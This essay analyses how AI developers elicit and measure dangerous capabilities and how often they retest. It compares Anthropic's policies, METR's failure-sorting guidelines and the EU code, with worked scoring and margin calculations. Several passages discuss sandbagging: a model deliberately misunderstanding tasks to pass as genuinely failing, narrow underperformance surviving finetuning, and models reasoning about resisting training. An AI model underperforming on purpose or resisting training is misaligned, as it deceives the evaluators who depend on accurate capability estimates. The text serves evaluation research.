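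Some researchers are looking for methods that need no examples. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) looks for components of the model that suppress an ability and intervenes on them. To find candidates, it compares how the model behaves normally with how it behaves when the tester writes the first words of its answer, which alone recovers part of the hidden ability. Such methods might eventually help with models that surpass their testers, but so far researchers have developed them on models with a known hidden ability, where they can check whether the methods recover it.

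### Eliciting an ability or teaching it

When finetuning raises a model's score, it may have drawn out an ability the model already had or taught it a new one. Greenblatt and colleagues illustrate the difference with prompts. A model that translates French when asked to imitate a professional translator already had the ability, whereas a prompt that includes a French-English dictionary supplies part of it.

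Finetuning makes it even harder to tell whether an ability was revealed or created. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that good enough examples can teach a model behaviour it would never have produced by itself. But reinforcement learning that keeps the model close to its original behaviour may only make existing behaviour more frequent.

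In Taylor and colleagues' contest, finetuning sometimes seems to have taught models abilities rather than revealed hidden ones. Giving Oak its password raised its score on hacking contests by 13 points, but finetuning it on one example raised the score by about 35. At least some of the extra 22 points must have come from something other than removing the sandbagging. Several models, including some that weren't sandbagging, became nearly perfect at noughts and crosses after seeing a single game. Their opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every time by copying the winning moves.

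The starting score can't settle the question. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that an ability which is present but hidden can look exactly like one that is absent. They propose measuring how much the model absorbs during training. The cost of an answer, in bits, is −log₂ of the probability the model gave to the correct answer, so a probability of 1/32 costs 5 bits and a probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit. Then, adding up over all the training examples,

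information absorbed = sum of (cost of each example before training on it − average cost of a new example after all the training)

Suppose two models each start with a loss of 5 bits per answer and finish at 1 bit after finetuning on 100 examples. The first drops to 1 bit after a single example, so it has absorbed 5 − 1 = 4 bits. The second improves steadily, averaging about 2 bits above its final loss, so it has absorbed about 100 × 2 = 200 bits. Their scores before and after are identical, but the first pattern suggests the model already had the ability, while the second looks more like the model learned it from the examples.

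The measure isn't a complete test, because a quick early gain can also come from learning the expected answer format. So far, Donoway and colleagues support their theory with proofs and toy models rather than tests of dangerous abilities.

Leaving knowledge out of the pretraining data doesn't guarantee that the model lacks it either. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, with no substantial effect on the model's biology scores. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025), which tested models trained on biological sequences instead of ordinary text, found that finetuning could recover some of the abilities developers had tried to filter out. One model still contained useful information internally without any finetuning.

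Whether finetuning revealed an ability or taught it matters most when attackers can only write prompts. Attackers who have the weights can finetune the model too, so a taught ability is as dangerous as a hidden one, provided they can get the data and pay for the training. In the invented example at the start, finetuning raised M's score from 40 to 55. If M already had those 15 points of ability, a user with a clever prompt might reach them before the next round of tests, so the safety margin has to cover them. If the practice tasks taught M something new, users who can only prompt it probably won't reach 55. Testers who can't tell which happened should include all 15 points in the margin.

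## What counts as adequate elicitation?

Testers can always write one more prompt or run one more round of finetuning, so a standard for adequate elicitation has to specify when they may stop. Anthropic's policy at first based the stopping point on a share of a model's training cost, and later on what a realistic attacker could do. METR's guidelines base it on the reasons a model fails, and the European Union's code of practice bases it on the best methods currently in use. A test can meet one of these standards but not another.

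### From a share of the training cost to a realistic attacker

Anthropic's 2023 policy defined an ASL-3 model as one that could do certain dangerous things either immediately or after post-training work costing "less than 1% of the total training cost". This didn't require testers to spend any particular amount, but it set the range of post-training work they had to account for. If a model cost $100 million to train, Anthropic could clear it only by showing that less than $1 million of finetuning, scaffolding and prompting wouldn't make it dangerous. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in October 2024, it described the rule slightly differently, listing "using 1% of compute for elicitation" among the details it was removing.

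Anthropic reasoned that an attacker could almost certainly remove a model's safety training for less than the 1% figure, so refusals shouldn't count in the model's favour. An auditor can also check a percentage of cost against the bills.

Cost is a poor measure of effort, though. If M's successor costs $1 billion to train, the allowance rises from $1 million to $10 million, even though attackers' budgets haven't grown. Some enhancements, such as a scorer that chooses among 100 solutions, also cost very little to develop but a lot to use. A clever prompt takes almost no computation to create but may take an expert weeks to find.

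For its tests of autonomy, Anthropic planned a separate limit of roughly $1,000 per attempt, about the price of eight hours of a human expert's time. Testers would raise the limit to allow for known efficiency gains that they hadn't yet implemented. They would train the model on tasks similar but not identical to the test tasks, and someone would read the step-by-step transcripts to see why attempts failed. If the model kept giving up or repeating the same steps with money left, the testers might be able to fix that with a better scaffold or more training.

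Version 2.0 replaced the percentage with a requirement to show that researchers with enough resources "to extrapolate to realistic attackers" couldn't get sufficiently useful results from the model. Anthropic told staff to assume that someone might jailbreak the model or steal its weights, and therefore to test it without safety training that could hide its abilities. They also had to consider what scaffolding, finetuning and expert prompting would add. At a minimum, they would finetune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little as possible.

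Anthropic explained that specific methods may become outdated as research advances. That is a good reason not to list techniques, but a weaker reason to drop a spending figure, which doesn't specify any technique. Anthropic gave a better reason for also removing a sixfold safety margin in effective compute. It wrote that the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to set the margin precisely.

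A standard based on a realistic attacker is closer to what worries a developer than one based on a percentage, but it is much harder to check because nobody can observe the attacker. For the policy's threshold on helping people with basic technical backgrounds make weapons, Anthropic imagined attackers with funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start. It compared what they could do with full access to the model to what they could do with the online resources of 2023, and conceded that this comparison is hard to make in practice. The policy ideally allowed about a month for testing and the decision, so testers have to extrapolate from a few weeks of their own work to what an attacker could do in a year.

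Version 2.0 set a lower standard than Version 1.0 in one respect. Version 1.0 measured models against the best elicitation techniques Anthropic knew of, while Version 2.0 considered only "widely accessible" techniques, meaning those that a moderately resourced group could use without confidential information or a lot of custom infrastructure. A powerful training method known only inside Anthropic would have counted in 2023 but not necessarily in 2024. Excluding such a method is reasonable while it stays secret, but someone who can steal the model's weights may be able to steal the method too.

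The written minimum also didn't mention best-of-N sampling or chain-of-thought prompting, the two techniques that Anthropic had just admitted were missing from some of its tests. A team could therefore have met the minimum without using either technique.

### METR's procedure

METR's guidelines are for testers who can't do everything an attacker might. METR wanted a score that reflects what a model could do with a moderate amount of further elicitation effort, without requiring testers to make all of that effort.

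The testers begin by finetuning the model for instruction following, tool use and working as an agent. METR (2024) based this advice on its GPT-4 experiment, in which OpenAI's post-training raised the score far more than METR's own work did. The testers then put the model in the best scaffold available, which must at least let it reason in writing, use a command line and read the output, and manage tasks too long for its context window. If the model follows instructions noticeably worse than earlier generations did, the set-up isn't ready. If there are several versions of the model or scaffold, the testers use the one that scores highest.

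Next, evaluators work on a development set of practice tasks. They run the model, find the most important causes of failure, fix what they can and run it again. METR lets them stop once they have removed every trivial failure and dealt with all the other major types. If new types keep appearing, addressing the five biggest causes is enough. The rule sets no minimum number of hours or dollars, so the amount of work depends on how varied and unusual the model's failures are.

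The testers then run the model on a separate test set, read every run that fell short of the best possible score, and write down why. They sort the failures into spurious failures, real failures and tradeoffs:

- A spurious failure has an easy fix that works on almost any task. The model refuses, or a bug crashes the agent, or the model does half the job and suggests that somebody else finish it. An attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot the mistake and correct it, and the model tends to make it repeatedly and in the same direction.
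- A real failure has no obvious fix. The model misunderstands a difficult concept, for instance, or can't make use of something it read earlier.
- A tradeoff has an easy fix for the task at hand, but the fix may do harm elsewhere. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, while the same agent told to hurry may make careless mistakes on other tasks.

Real failures count as failures in the score. Testers correct spurious failures by repairing the problem and rerunning the task, repairing it and letting the model continue from that point, or counting the run as a success. METR lets testers either correct tradeoff failures as if they were spurious, or reduce them on the development set and accept whatever remains in the test.

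### Sixty failures and four possible scores

Suppose a team gives M 100 test tasks with good tools, and M passes 40. The team reads the transcripts of the 60 failed tasks and sorts them as follows (all numbers are invented).

| Why M failed | Tasks | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Refused the task | 5 | Spurious |
| Received instructions that a bug had cut short | 3 | Spurious |
| Submitted an unchecked answer with plenty of tokens left | 8 | Spurious |
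| Waited for a person to confirm something | 2 | Spurious |
| Checked every step and ran out of tokens | 6 | Tradeoff |
| Used a browsing tool that displayed a page wrongly | 4 | Tradeoff |
| Misunderstood a technical point | 17 | Real |
| Lost track of earlier information | 9 | Real |
| Lacked expertise in the subject | 6 | Real |

Counting all 18 spurious failures as successes would raise M's score from 40 to 58. That is probably too generous, because a model that stops refusing may still write a bad exploit. M passed 40 of the other 82 tasks, or 49%. If the team fixed the problems and reran the 18 tasks, M would pass about 9 of them at the same rate, for a score of 49.

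The team could also correct the 10 tradeoffs. Counting all 28 failures as successes would then give a score of 68. If the team instead assumes that reruns of those 28 tasks would succeed at M's pass rate on the other 72 (40/72, or 56%), they would add about 16 successes, for a score of 56.

| | Spurious failures only | Tradeoffs corrected too |
|---|---|---|
| Repair and rerun | 49 | 56 |
| Count as successes | 58 | 68 |

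In the earlier example, the threshold was 70 and the margin 20, so the developer had to treat M as dangerous at 50 or more. The uncorrected score of 40 is well below that. Rerunning only the spurious failures gives 49, and the other three corrections give 50 or more. METR's guidelines allow all four corrections, so a developer that wants to release M has an obvious reason to choose the one that gives 49. In a case this close, the team should publish all four scores and the counts used to calculate them.

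METR anticipated some of this. Researchers may not use their discretion over exclusions and reruns to lower the total, and a significantly lower total after such changes is evidence of gaming. The team must also decide how to treat a type of failure while working on the development set, before it sees the test results. An outside reviewer can read the transcripts and check that each run counted as a failure has an explanation and belongs in a category the guidelines allow the team to leave uncorrected.

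Other warning signs come from the pattern of scores. If M does badly even on easy tasks, the elicitation may be at fault. If its scores on one ten-point task are 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8, the task may be ambiguous or the agent may be crashing. A much higher score on the development set suggests the team has tuned M too closely to the practice tasks. METR suggests running the whole procedure on an older model whose ability is known, and perhaps on a password-locked model to see whether the procedure recovers the hidden performance.

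That last check matters because M could deliberately misunderstand a technical point. Its transcript would look like those of the 17 real misunderstandings, and the team would leave the failure in the score. Sorting failures by cause works well for bugs and bad habits but gives little protection against sandbagging.

At the end, the team declares that it knows of no easy way to improve M's score dramatically and that it believes its safety margin is large enough. The team doesn't have to rule out every surprise, since, as METR points out, another group might try 100 strategies and find one that works very well within a week. Ideally, though, METR would have a second team try to beat the score, and would later compare the model's actual performance with the projection. A six-month retest of the same model could have provided that comparison by showing whether January's margin was big enough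 for July.

METR's *Resources* gives an optimistic estimate of one month for a small team with experience and a working set-up to do this work. That would have used up the whole month Anthropic's policy allowed, leaving no time for the decision. Outside testers often have less time. METR apparently had about ten days to test OpenAI's o1 in 2024, and still couldn't put a confident upper limit on the model's abilities, partly because many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

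METR published the guidelines in March 2024 as informed guesses. It hadn't yet run a full evaluation with them or confirmed by experiment that failures fall naturally into these groups. Models have changed a great deal since then, and a list of GPT-4's recurring failures may not describe those of an agent that works for hours. A team can still apply the basic idea to any model whose transcripts it can read.

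### The European code

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) has a safety and security chapter for companies whose general-purpose AI (GPAI) models pose what the EU calls systemic risk. Companies that sign it accept the principle that they will often have to use at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

The exception is sensible and follows the same reasoning as the defence of the Claude 3 tests. It lets a developer with a small, weak model stop early, but not one with a strong model.

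The code's Appendix 3.2 applies the principle to elicitation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), testers must use methods that minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model. These methods must also match what potential attackers could do and how the developer expects people to use the model. The appendix's examples of things to adjust are test-time compute, rate limits, scaffolding, tools, finetuning and prompt engineering.

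The requirement that tests match expected use would catch some serious mistakes. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's low first score on ARC-AGI-3 came from a set-up without two settings that OpenAI recommends to its ordinary customers. A test of dangerous capabilities without those settings would not match how people use the model, however much the testers spent on it.

A "state of the art" standard rises without an amendment whenever someone publishes a better scaffold, which solves the problem Anthropic gave as its reason for dropping fixed methods. But it is hard to decide what the state of the art is. Of two scaffolds, the one that worked better for Claude Opus 5 worked worse for GPT-6 Astra, and often only the developer knows which method suits its model.

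AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* quotes the code's requirement that signatories have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models. An independent team is less likely than the developer to stop early because it likes the result. But with ten days and a generic scaffold, it may well get a lower score than the developer's staff would. To get both independence and strong elicitation, the developer has to give the outside team its best scaffold, a helpful-only version of the model and enough time.

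The table shows how each standard would treat the score of 40 that M achieved with good tools but without extra finetuning.

| What testers measure adequacy against | Is 40 good enough as a final score? |
|---|---|
| Anything achievable for 1% of the training cost (2023) | No, if finetuning for that amount would raise it |
| A realistic attacker (2024) | Only if such an attacker couldn't do better by finetuning stolen weights |
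| The causes of failure (METR) | Only after correcting the spurious failures |
| The state of the art (EU) | No, unless 40 is low enough to rule out the risk anyway |

The British AI Security Institute's protocol treats elicitation as a series of experiments. Its work on hacking adds a practical test of whether the effort is sufficient, by raising the token budget and checking whether the score levels off. The Frontier Model Forum advises firms to explain how they will judge whether a model has met a threshold, but leaves the level of elicitation effort up to them.

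### When a failed attempt limits the risk

A test can follow any of these standards and still reveal little about what will happen in use. Redwood Research has set out what else has to be true. In a test for misuse, the developer's red team stands in for the attackers. If the red team is at least as capable as every attacker it represents, and it fails, then the attackers should fail too:

best result by the red team ≥ best result by any attacker it stands in for

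Checking this condition mostly means comparing labour and skill. Redwood Research gives the example of a red team of 100 full-time contractors who stand in for lone-wolf terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber the terrorists and are individually more skilled. When the open-source community publishes a better method, the contractors can read about it as easily as the terrorists can, so the contractors stay ahead as long as the developer keeps retesting.

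A test can therefore be adequate for one threshold but not for another. The same 100 contractors may be a good substitute for amateurs but not for a government laboratory. In 2025 Anthropic added a higher weapons threshold for models that would substantially help moderately resourced state programmes with expert teams of their own. By this argument, a red team would have to be at least as good as those experts to show that a model falls below that threshold. Such a team is much harder to recruit, and adding more ordinary contractors isn't an obvious substitute.

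Even an excellent red team may get a false result if the model performs worse in the test than it will in use. Redwood Research treats this as a separate problem. Helpful-only training should remove a general reluctance to do harm, because the model would show that reluctance during training, where the developer can correct it. Narrow sandbagging is more likely to survive. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, finetunes the model on five and tests it on the other five. If the model underperforms only on a task about colluding with other models, and that task is in the test group, the finetuning does not train against the underperformance.

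If a model sandbags on only a few tasks, its low scores on them may look odd beside the rest. Ordinary training is more likely to remove sandbagging that affects many tasks, since engineers are constantly trying to make the model better at useful work. But testers can only notice an odd score if they know roughly what to expect, and nobody has a good idea of how well a model should do at, for instance, controlling its internal activity to fool a monitoring tool.

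When Redwood Research made this argument, it thought that models could barely reason about such strategies and probably couldn't do so reliably. If so, a helpful-only model and good prompting were enough. The case for treating them as enough is weaker now that Jang and colleagues have found frontier models reasoning explicitly about how to resist training. A developer that relied on this argument should check whether it still holds for each new model.

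### When experts overstate what users can do

The opposite error is a score higher than real users will achieve. This can happen if the model memorised a solution from its training data, or if a bug marks a bad answer as correct. METR lets testers exclude a task as memorised only if they have specific evidence, such as long passages copied from an existing solution; an unusually high score isn't enough. Testers may change and rerun a task that seemed too easy only if they find a clear bug, or if a new attempt by a person shows that the task is much easier than they thought. These rules are stricter than the ones for failures because a developer would often like to explain away its model's successes.

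An accurate score can also mislead about what novices could do. An expert with a helpful-only model knows what to ask, notices a bad answer and asks again. A novice may do none of this, and a chatbot can't supply manual skill. In 2023 Anthropic suggested measuring the difference as part of testing its safeguards. It would divide people with roughly the skills of real attackers into groups with and without the model, and compare their results.

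Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial of this general kind in February 2026, with 153 novices working in a physical laboratory. Of the 77 who had help from AI, 4 completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 who didn't have it (6.6%).

This evidence is valuable because most tests of biological risk use written questions and don't measure whether anyone can do the physical work. It supports the suspicion that a high score on a written test overstates what a novice can achieve in the lab.

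But nine successes are too few for a precise estimate. A rough 95% interval for the effect of AI runs from 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better, so the trial can't rule out a near doubling of the completion rate. If AI help raised completion from 6.6% to 12%, a trial of this size would miss the effect most of the time. The tasks were also so hard for novices that almost everyone failed, and the completion rate doesn't measure whether people with AI got further before failing.

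The trial used models from mid-2025, and its critics reply that much stronger ones have appeared since. They are right that it can't rule out risk from a 2026 model. The participants also can't have had the full year that Anthropic's definition gave an attacker, because the results came out less than a year after the models did.

A developer shouldn't substitute a novice trial for expert elicitation, even if the trial is large and uses a current model. The trial estimates what a typical person achieves with today's prompts, while the danger may come from the most persistent of thousands of people. Experts can also write down the prompts that worked or build them into a tool anyone can use, which removes part of the difference between experts and novices without any change to the model. The part that depends on laboratory skill will probably last longer. If experts succeed and novices fail,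 the developer learns something about who is dangerous with the model today, but it still has to include the experts' result in its safety margin.

### What an outside reader can check

To judge whether a published test was adequate, a reader needs to know which checkpoint the testers used, whether they removed its refusals, what scaffold it ran in, how many tokens and attempts they allowed, and why the model failed. Developers publish some of this. The Future of Life Institute compared the disclosures of eight companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek, for models available in 2025. It notes that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had flexible token limits in the hacking tests and pass@5 results in some of the weapons tests.

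Details like these change what a score means. A model with a 20% chance of solving a task per attempt has a pass@5 of about 67%, so a reader who mistook that for a single-attempt score would think the model far more reliable than it is. But a reader who knows the number of attempts still can't tell whether five were enough. To show that, the developer would have to publish results for several numbers of attempts, or at least say whether the score was still rising at five.

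AISI's report on Claude Mythos Preview is a good example of how to report elicitation effort. It gives the token limit and the number of attempts and successes. It also states that results were still improving at the limit, so readers can see that the result is a lower bound.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) instead assesses the company's activities as a whole, including models that Anthropic runs only internally, and often draws on the system cards for its account of capabilities. It also considers whether it is safe to keep Sonnet 4 under the lighter ASL-2 safeguards, as Anthropic was still doing nine months after releasing the model. The summary describes Opus 4.6 as having high levels of knowledge in biology and chemistry, and Sonnet 4 as noticeably weaker. That may well be right, but a reader can't tell from it how far Sonnet 4 is from a threshold, or how much better prompts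 and tools would have to get before the model crossed it.

Some of the most important facts are hard to publish. A detailed account of how testers got a model to help with a biological weapon would also help an attacker, and Anthropic removed an entire appendix from its report. Outsiders can rerun a public benchmark on a released model, but they usually can't get the helpful-only version, the private tasks or the transcripts. So if a tester classifies 17 failures as real, outsiders can't check whether a better prompt would have fixed them.

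An external reviewer with enough access could judge whether elicitation was adequate. By July 2026, Anthropic's policy had separate provisions for selecting outside reviewers of its risk reports, for their timing and access, and for what their reviews should contain. Reading a sample of failed transcripts would be a good use of that access. A reviewer who finds many easy fixes can conclude that the testers stopped too early, even without knowing how high the score could have gone.

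## Is six months of calendar time a good measure of accumulated improvement?

Six months of calendar time is a poor measure of improvement, because one half-year can bring almost no progress and the next a new kind of model. The main attraction of a calendar trigger is instead that it is easy to check. A reviewer needs only two dates to see whether testers tested on time, whereas judging whether they tried hard enough means reading failed transcripts. Six months could still work as a maximum gap between tests if the developer keeps a wide enough safety margin. On rough assumptions, the margin in Anthropic's first policy was just wide enough for tests every three months and too narrow for tests every six.

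### What a date is good for

Anthropic measured in months because it had no metric for post-training gains. It could have counted hours of engineering work or releases of its agent software, but a developer controls those. A company that wants to skip a round of tests can argue that its new scaffold is minor or that a better prompt helps in only one field, but it can't dispute that six months have passed. The loose word "routinely" weakened this advantage, though better drafting would have restored it.

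Two lapses that Anthropic reported in its review of its first year show the difference. Besides the three-day delay, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish the sixfold safety margin in its policy. The second lapse is much more serious, because the margin protects people between tests. But Anthropic could state the delay to the day, while for the margin it had relied on "empirical observations and rough predictions".

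The months also keep passing when the developer does nothing, which is useful because other people go on publishing prompts and tools.

Anthropic relied less on the calendar than on computation, though. Its statement for the UK's 2023 AI safety summit described regular tests along the compute scaling curve. Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2024, describes a quarterly retest of the company's most capable model, so by that description an older model still in service got no quarterly retest.

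### What months fail to count

The phrase "six months' worth" of improvement assumes that every half-year brings about the same amount. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) explains why this can be false even without a surprising discovery. A new method may develop slowly, then bring rapid gains as its use spreads, then run out of easy opportunities. The pace also depends on whether one measures improvement per hour of work or per month. Suppose an improvement to M takes 100 hours of skilled work this year and a similar one takes 200 hours next year. If AI agents do most of the extra work, the second improvement can still take less calendar time.

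The arrival of reasoning models in late 2024 is a good example of a jump. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale of capability. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year on average. Among the notable models they list, GPT-4 scored 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81 in its June 2024 version, and OpenAI's o1, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, 2.28. Dividing the increases by the average rate shows how uneven the progress was:

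| Period | Months that passed | Rise in best listed score | Months of average progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to June 2024 | 15 | 0.21 | About 5 |
| June to December 2024 | 6 | 0.47 | About 10 |

A six-month rule would have required two rounds of tests in the slow period and a single round, at the end, in the fast one.

The table compares different models from different companies, so it doesn't show how much an unchanged model would have gained. But o1's long reasoning came largely from reinforcement learning after pretraining, a kind of progress that a trigger based on the pretrained model misses.

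Progress in pretraining has been even more uneven over its longer history. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured efficiency gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to the transformers that language models use today. A better balance between model size and training data accounts for most of the rest. Very few months in such a period have gains close to the monthly average.

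A sudden improvement is most dangerous just after a round of tests. If a new training method appears in February, a January result for M is out of date for almost all of the six months until the next test. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer could order an early test, but M's safety would then depend on the officer noticing the new method.

The opposite problem is that the date may hardly matter, because frequent releases like Anthropic's in 2025 set the testing schedule instead.

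### How the interval and the margin depend on each other

In version 1.0 of the policy, Anthropic aimed for a 6x gap in effective compute between its warning scores and the level that worried it. The gap was larger than the 4x interval between tests so that training could continue safely while the tests took place. Anthropic raised post-training progress as a reason for the margin only in a remark about higher safety levels, where it thought the pace of that progress might justify a more conservative margin.

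So a factor of 6/4 = 1.5 had to cover everything else: training during the tests, better elicitation before the next round, and any ability the testers had missed. A simple worst-case calculation, which is not Anthropic's and uses assumed growth rates, shows how much of this the factor could cover.

Suppose a developer may add up to 4x effective compute before it has to test again. Post-training gains multiply the model's effective compute by g each year, the next round of tests ends m months after the last one, and the testers understate the model's ability by a factor e, where e = 1 means they missed nothing. Then

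margin ≥ 4 × e × g^(m/12)

The factors multiply because a better scaffold also helps the larger model. If g = 3 and the developer tests every six months, with one more month for the testing itself, then m = 7. Post-training gains in that time come to 3^(7/12) ≈ 1.9, and the margin has to be at least 4 × 1.9 = 7.6. With perfect elicitation (e = 1), the results are:

| Assumed post-training gain per year (g) | Tests every three months (m = 4) | Tests every six months (m = 7) |
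|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5.0x | 6.0x |
| 3x | 5.8x | 7.6x |
| 6x | 7.3x | 11.4x |

If post-training gains multiply a model's effective compute by 3x a year, the old 6x margin just covers a three-month interval but not a six-month one. It covers six months only if those gains no more than double effective compute each year. At 6x a year, the margin is too small for either interval.

The formula leaves out training that continues during the tests. Including it would make the required margin larger. But few developers will use the whole fourfold allowance and the whole interval at once. Version 1.0's definition of effective compute included finetuning in principle, so the formula may also count some gains twice.

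The most important term is probably e. Davidson and colleagues estimated that step-by-step reasoning improved results on many tests by more than a ninefold increase in training computation would, and Anthropic had left this technique out of some of its own tests. If the ninefold figure applied to one of those tests, the margin would have to be 4 × 9 = 36x before any time had passed. Waiting three extra months at 3x a year multiplies the required margin by only 3^(3/12) ≈ 1.3.

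This argument for Anthropic's decision to test less often is stronger than the one Anthropic gave. At g = 3, the longer interval is worthwhile if the extra time lets testers reduce e by about a quarter, and at g = 6 by a little over a third. Adding one missing technique could easily reduce e by that much. But the benefit depends on testers using the extra time this way, and Anthropic published no estimate of e before or after the change.

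The formula also suggests that testing at smaller increases in effective compute is an easier way to reduce the required margin than shortening the six-month interval. When g = 3, halving the interval to three months lowers the margin from 7.6x to 5.8x, while keeping it at six months but testing at every doubling of effective compute lowers the margin to 3.8x. Under Version 2.0, when a model came out just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could similarly limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready.

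### From a fixed margin to a forecast

Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure as too precise for the science of evaluation and relied on informal forecasts in version 2.0. Version 1.0 had already called for internal forecasts before each training run, but only to inform executives and the board. Version 2.0 made forecasts part of the case for clearing a model.

In the Claude 3 evaluation report, Anthropic's teams informally estimated how likely the model was to reach warning scores after three more months of better elicitation, with no further pretraining. They put the chance at roughly 30% for autonomy, 30% for at least one of the warning scores for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 5% for hacking. They also said these warning scores would probably change before the next round of testing.

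The chance of reaching a warning score grows with the interval between tests. If forecasts like these give a 30% chance in each three-month period, the chance over six months is 1 − 0.7² = 51%. A warning score is set below the real threshold, so reaching it doesn't mean the model is dangerous. But a 51% chance is high enough that a developer should expect to need either stronger safeguards or harder tests by the end of the six months.

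Unlike a fixed margin, a forecast can take account of a newly published method. It was also more honest than claiming a precise 6x that some of the tests had never established. But an informal forecast gives outsiders no number to hold the company to. In October 2024, a month after OpenAI released a preview of o1, Anthropic judged the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, and said that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

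### How fast do post-training gains grow?

Anthropic's own figure for g was 3x a year. It appears in a footnote to version 2.0, as part of an estimate that effective compute had been growing 35x a year: 4.2x from more computation, 2.8x from better algorithms and 3x from post-training enhancements. Anthropic gave references for the first two numbers but called the third an "informal estimate". *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* suggests the 3x figure might be too high.

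At these rates, computation and algorithms together grow about 12x a year and increase fourfold in a little under seven months, close to the six-month limit. Post-training gains alone would take about 15 months to reach fourfold. The calendar condition was therefore stricter than the compute condition, because it required testing after a smaller expected gain. This is a fair argument for six months, but it depends entirely on the informal estimate.

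There is little direct evidence to replace calendar time as the measure. Eli and Joel found too little data for a reliable trend and called for new experiments, including some on tasks relevant to dangerous capabilities. The usual substitute is the rate of algorithmic progress, or how quickly the computation needed for a given level of ability falls. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on government control of advanced AI, reports estimates from 3x to 60x a year. For tests every six months, the formula gives margins of 7.6x and about 44x at those two values, a range too wide to set a policy by.

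The best-known estimates are near the bottom of that range. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares several. In one, the pretraining computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months from 2012 to 2023, which is a fall of about 2.7x a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.8x to 6.3x. In another, the price of reaching a fixed score with open-weight models on a set of graduate-level science questions fell by 3.2x a year, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Both are close to Anthropic's 3x, but they support it only weakly because they measure something else.

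The pretraining estimate describes how much more cheaply a developer could train a new model. M is already pretrained, so more efficient pretraining methods don't improve it. Better prompts and tools can improve M without changing what it would cost to train M again.

Researchers also usually infer algorithmic progress instead of observing it. As *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains, they attribute to algorithms whatever improvement the extra training computation can't explain, much as economists estimate productivity. In the standard model, capability C equals algorithmic quality A times training computation T, so A = C/T. The paper considers this model wrong because past algorithmic gains have mostly favoured large models. It gives an extreme alternative:

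C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose T is 10 and A rises from 8 to 20, in arbitrary units. The standard model predicts that capability rises from 80 to 200. The alternative predicts a rise to only 100, because the AI model is too small to use the rest of the improvement. Real data shows a milder version of this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares an earlier estimate of 22,000x over a decade (about 2.7x a year) with a gain of perhaps 20x for very small training runs (about 1.35x a year). If post-training gains also depend on the model, a value of g measured on one model may be wrong for another.

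It may be wrong for another company too. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that algorithmic improvements shared across the industry raised efficiency 7.5x over the period it studied, but that developers' own technologies made the computation needed for a given level of ability differ by up to 61x. An industry average would be inaccurate for a developer at either end of that range.

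METR's time horizons are more tempting as a substitute, because they come from tests of agents doing long tasks and so include post-training work. For a doubling time of d days, growth over six months is 2^(183/d):

| Doubling time | Growth in time horizon over six months |
|---|---|
| 89 days (METR's trend since 2024) | 4.2x |
| Four months | 2.8x |
| 207 days (about METR's long-run trend since 2019) | 1.8x |

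Ho and colleagues also arrive at about 2.8x, since their capability trend implies that time horizons grow 7.6x a year.

These numbers can't replace g^(m/12) in the formula. The trends compare new models with old ones, so they include better pretraining as well as better elicitation. They are also measured in human working time, not effective compute. If effective compute grew 35x a year while time horizons grew 7.6x, a 2.8x longer horizon would correspond to about 6x more effective compute. The table does show how much the growth in six months depends on the period. A rule written for the slow trend allows more than twice as much growth between tests under the fast one.

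The direct way to measure g is to keep one model unchanged and test it every few months with the best methods then available. A developer that followed the six-month rule for its older models would have collected this data as a by-product.

### A shorter clock, a measured trigger or constant testing

Returning to a three-month interval would limit the damage from a jump, but it would double the work. METR's optimistic estimate is that a full round takes a small, experienced team a month, so the team would spend four months of the year on testing instead of two and have less time to improve its methods. The shorter interval would also have limited benefits. The fourfold compute allowance alone would require a 4x margin even if testing took no time, and a hurried team may increase e by more than the shorter wait saves.

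A developer could instead retest when M has measurably improved. It would run a set of cheap automated tests on M every month with the latest prompts and scaffolds, and start a full round once the results had risen by a fixed amount. Raw scores are a poor measure for this because a point means different things on different tests. Ho and colleagues offer one way to convert them. They model the score on a benchmark as

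score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0% and 100%. When α = 1, going from 95% to 97% takes as much extra capability as going from 50% to 63%.

The developer could then define "six months' worth" as, for example, half the average yearly rise, or about 0.28 units. If M scored 40% on a test with α = 1, the trigger would fire at about 47%. Repeated runs of an unchanged agent can differ by up to 6 points on a coding benchmark, so a single benchmark would give many false alarms and the developer would need to combine several. The cost would still be low, since one pass through 100 tasks costs about $1,000 at the roughly $10 that AISI paid for a long run on a hacking task.

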